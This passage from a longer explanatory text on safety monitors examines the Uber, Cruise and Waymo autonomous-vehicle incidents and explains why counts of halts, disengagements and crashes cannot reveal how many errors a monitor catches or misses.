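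The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, with a separate radar and camera, which could have served as an independent monitor. It switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize one source of commands over the other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these results are a best case.

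Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when a collision was unavoidable. Whether the original delay was a reasonable precaution depends on how often the software had falsely detected emergencies, which data from one trip cannot show.

### Pulling over with a pedestrian under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her at about 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about six metres.

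Cruise (2024) filed the engineering firm Exponent's analysis of the crash with California's utilities regulator. The taxi's collision detector correctly detected an impact but misidentified its location. The impact was frontal, so the software should have made an emergency stop and stayed there. Instead, it classified the impact as a side collision and selected the milder response of pulling over to the outermost lane.

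The detector used the perception system's record of nearby objects to locate an impact. Just before the collision, only the pedestrian's raised leg was visible to the relevant laser sensors, and the record placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. The detector failed too because it relied on the same tracking that had lost her. The map also misplaced the edge of the outermost lane, so although the taxi was already in that lane, the software did not accept its position as a suitable place to stop.

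A different monitor, which continuously checked the taxi's hardware and software for malfunctions, ended the dragging. As the pedestrian's body resisted the movement, one rear wheel's rotation stopped matching that of the others, and this mismatch triggered a stop 5.8 seconds after the impact. The stop was useful, but it was a response to an apparent malfunction. The software never recognised that a person was under the car, although one camera showed her legs throughout. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), citing the investigators' report, notes that the taxi might have dragged her up to 30 metres if she had not affected the wheel.

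The taxi was trying to reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term means only a stable, stopped state and does not guarantee the lowest risk. He argues that a car that has probably just hit a pedestrian and then lost track of her should not move again without approval from a remote operator. Cruise's remote staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, when the taxi was already pulling over.

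Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the first impact. Koopman stresses that the taxi could have avoided it, because Exponent's calculations show that braking 0.78 seconds before the impact would have prevented contact. The taxi sent its first braking command 0.25 seconds before the impact.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. As in Tempe, a monitor that looked only for malfunctions would have detected nothing before it. Cruise still recalled the software, which was running in 950 vehicles. Cruise's description of the defect, quoted by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, was that the car might try to pull over after a collision when it should stay still.

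The public version of Exponent's analysis blacks out many details of the collision detector, including most of its inputs. Outsiders therefore cannot work out which other collisions it would misclassify.

### One power cut and many halts

In the Cruise crash, staying still would have been the safe response. Two years later, many driverless cars in San Francisco stayed still at once during a power cut. The power cut, on 20 December 2025, affected nearly a third of the city and put many traffic lights out of action.

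Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross, and the taxi waits for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but that a surge in these requests created a backlog and added to congestion.

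Waymo (2026) later reported to California's utilities regulator that 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. For the first few hours they had no notable difficulty with the dark signals. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal, and at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service. Its vehicles made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, which add up to at least 53 hours.

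More than 96% of these stops ended with the vehicle driving on by itself, and Waymo's staff or others had to retrieve the rest by hand. City officials' figure of more than 60 vehicles moved by hand, reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026), is consistent with this. At the hearing Wang describes, a city supervisor pointed to video of fire trucks and buses stuck behind stopped taxis. Waymo said it knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved one of its vehicles themselves.

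Such a backlog can form quickly. Suppose a fleet of 800 cars normally makes 400 requests an hour, and ten remote workers can each answer 60 an hour, or 600 in total. If a power cut raises the number of requests to 2,400 an hour, the queue grows by 1,800 an hour. After 20 minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a car that joins the queue then will wait an hour for an answer.

Each car's request for help might be reasonable on its own, but a single event can make all the cars need help at once, just as the same inputs can make both a component and its monitor fail. A company that plans its staffing as if cars needed help independently of one another will then have too few people.

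The same event can also disable the fallback. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, and warns that an earthquake or fire could leave hundreds of taxis blocking emergency routes. Waymo attributes the delays to the volume of requests but also mentions power failures at its own facilities. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, notes that some of the stopped taxis were blocking others, so freeing one might first require moving another.

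Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a region as having no power. A company manager told the hearing that taxis in such a region do not need to contact remote staff before crossing at a dark traffic light. This should prevent most of the queue of requests, but it also removes a check. How much this reduces safety depends on how often remote staff had prevented a dangerous crossing, which Waymo's figures for the day do not include.

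### What the counts include

Waymo's 1,593 stops are "stoppage events" as defined by the California Public Utilities Commission, which counts one when a driverless vehicle stands for at least 120 seconds and cannot proceed without outside help. The total is therefore not a count of halts by a monitor. It excludes shorter stops, so a car that waits 110 seconds at each of five junctions adds nothing to it. Waymo says the total may include ordinary traffic delays and stops caused by other drivers.

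The count also does not separate necessary halts from false alarms. A taxi that drove on after a remote worker replied might have needed the reply, or it might have been able to cross safely without it. Waymo told the regulator that without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain in every case whether the vehicle needed help. Dividing the 1,593 stops by the 7,000 signals would not give a halting rate, because many of the stops may have happened away from those signals.

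Another common measure is the number of disengagements, when automated driving ends and a person takes over. California has required companies that test automated cars to report disengagements caused by a failure of the technology or needed for safety. Each company must therefore decide which of its drivers' interventions were necessary. A low number may be due to a good system, easy roads, or leniency in deciding which interventions to count.

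A count of disengagements reveals little about Uber's fatal trip. The car's data contain two, and each would add one to the total. The first was an orderly handover about 19 minutes before the crash, when the operator took over three seconds after the system announced that it was disengaging. The second came far too late, when she turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact. The count would omit the one-second delay, because the delay involved neither a stop nor a handover. If a hazard disappeared during such a delay, nobody outside the company would learn that the software had detected it.

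Crash reports are an incomplete record of how automated vehicles behave. Uber's records list 37 crashes and incidents involving its test cars in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Unnecessary braking may have surprised some of the drivers behind, but the totals do not show whether it did. NHTSA looked into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians after receiving two crash reports that companies must file by law. It also found two public reports of the cars encroaching on people in pedestrian crossings. Cruise would not have had to report those encroachments under a rule that covers only crashes.

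Companies also influence what becomes known about the events they do report. According to the law firm that investigated Cruise's conduct, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the day after the crash. Cruise's representatives played or tried to play the full video but did not mention the dragging, and in three of the meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. The investigators found no proof of a deliberate attempt to mislead. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that after the power cut, Waymo at first refused to say how many vehicles had stalled, citing trade secrets. Waymo released the number of stops three weeks later, but still claims that the equivalent data in its quarterly reports are confidential.

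### Why the counts give no detection rate

Field data rarely show how many errors a monitor caught or missed. In the invented example of 1,000 road signs, the monitor stopped 40 wrong labels and 95 correct ones, and let 10 wrong labels through. If one of those 10 led to a crash and the other nine did no harm, the public data would show 135 halts and one crash. Counting every halt as a caught error and every crash as a missed one would give a detection rate of 135/136, or 99%, but the true rate is 40/50, or 80%.

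Trends are just as ambiguous. If halts fall by half, the component may be making fewer errors, or engineers may have made the monitor more permissive. For example, Waymo's taxis will probably stop less often in the next power cut because the company has changed when they request help, but that alone will not show whether they have become better at crossing junctions where the traffic lights are out.

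Extensive driving does not solve the problem. Uber's fleet had travelled the route in Tempe about 50,000 times before the fatal crash. According to the NTSB, the system's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The cars may well have mislabelled other people in the road without consequences, and counts of crashes or handovers would not include those errors.

Aviation has a longer tradition of investigating failures, but the two Airbus incidents that Littlewood and Rushby describe have the same limitation. The suppressed fuel warning and the blanked instruments came to light because something went wrong in flight, so they show how a monitor can fail but not how often monitors do. They also involved conventional monitors of conventional equipment, so they are a poor basis for estimating how well monitors of learned components perform.

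Companies could estimate how many errors their alarms missed by labelling a random sample of recordings in which no alarm went off, but this works only for errors that are fairly common. It would not have revealed the flaw in Cruise's collision response, which appeared only after a collision with a person low on the ground. Cruise had driven more than five million miles before one of its cars first injured a pedestrian, so its earlier recordings were unlikely to contain such a case. To find the flaw beforehand, engineers would have had to stage such a collision with a dummy or in a simulator.
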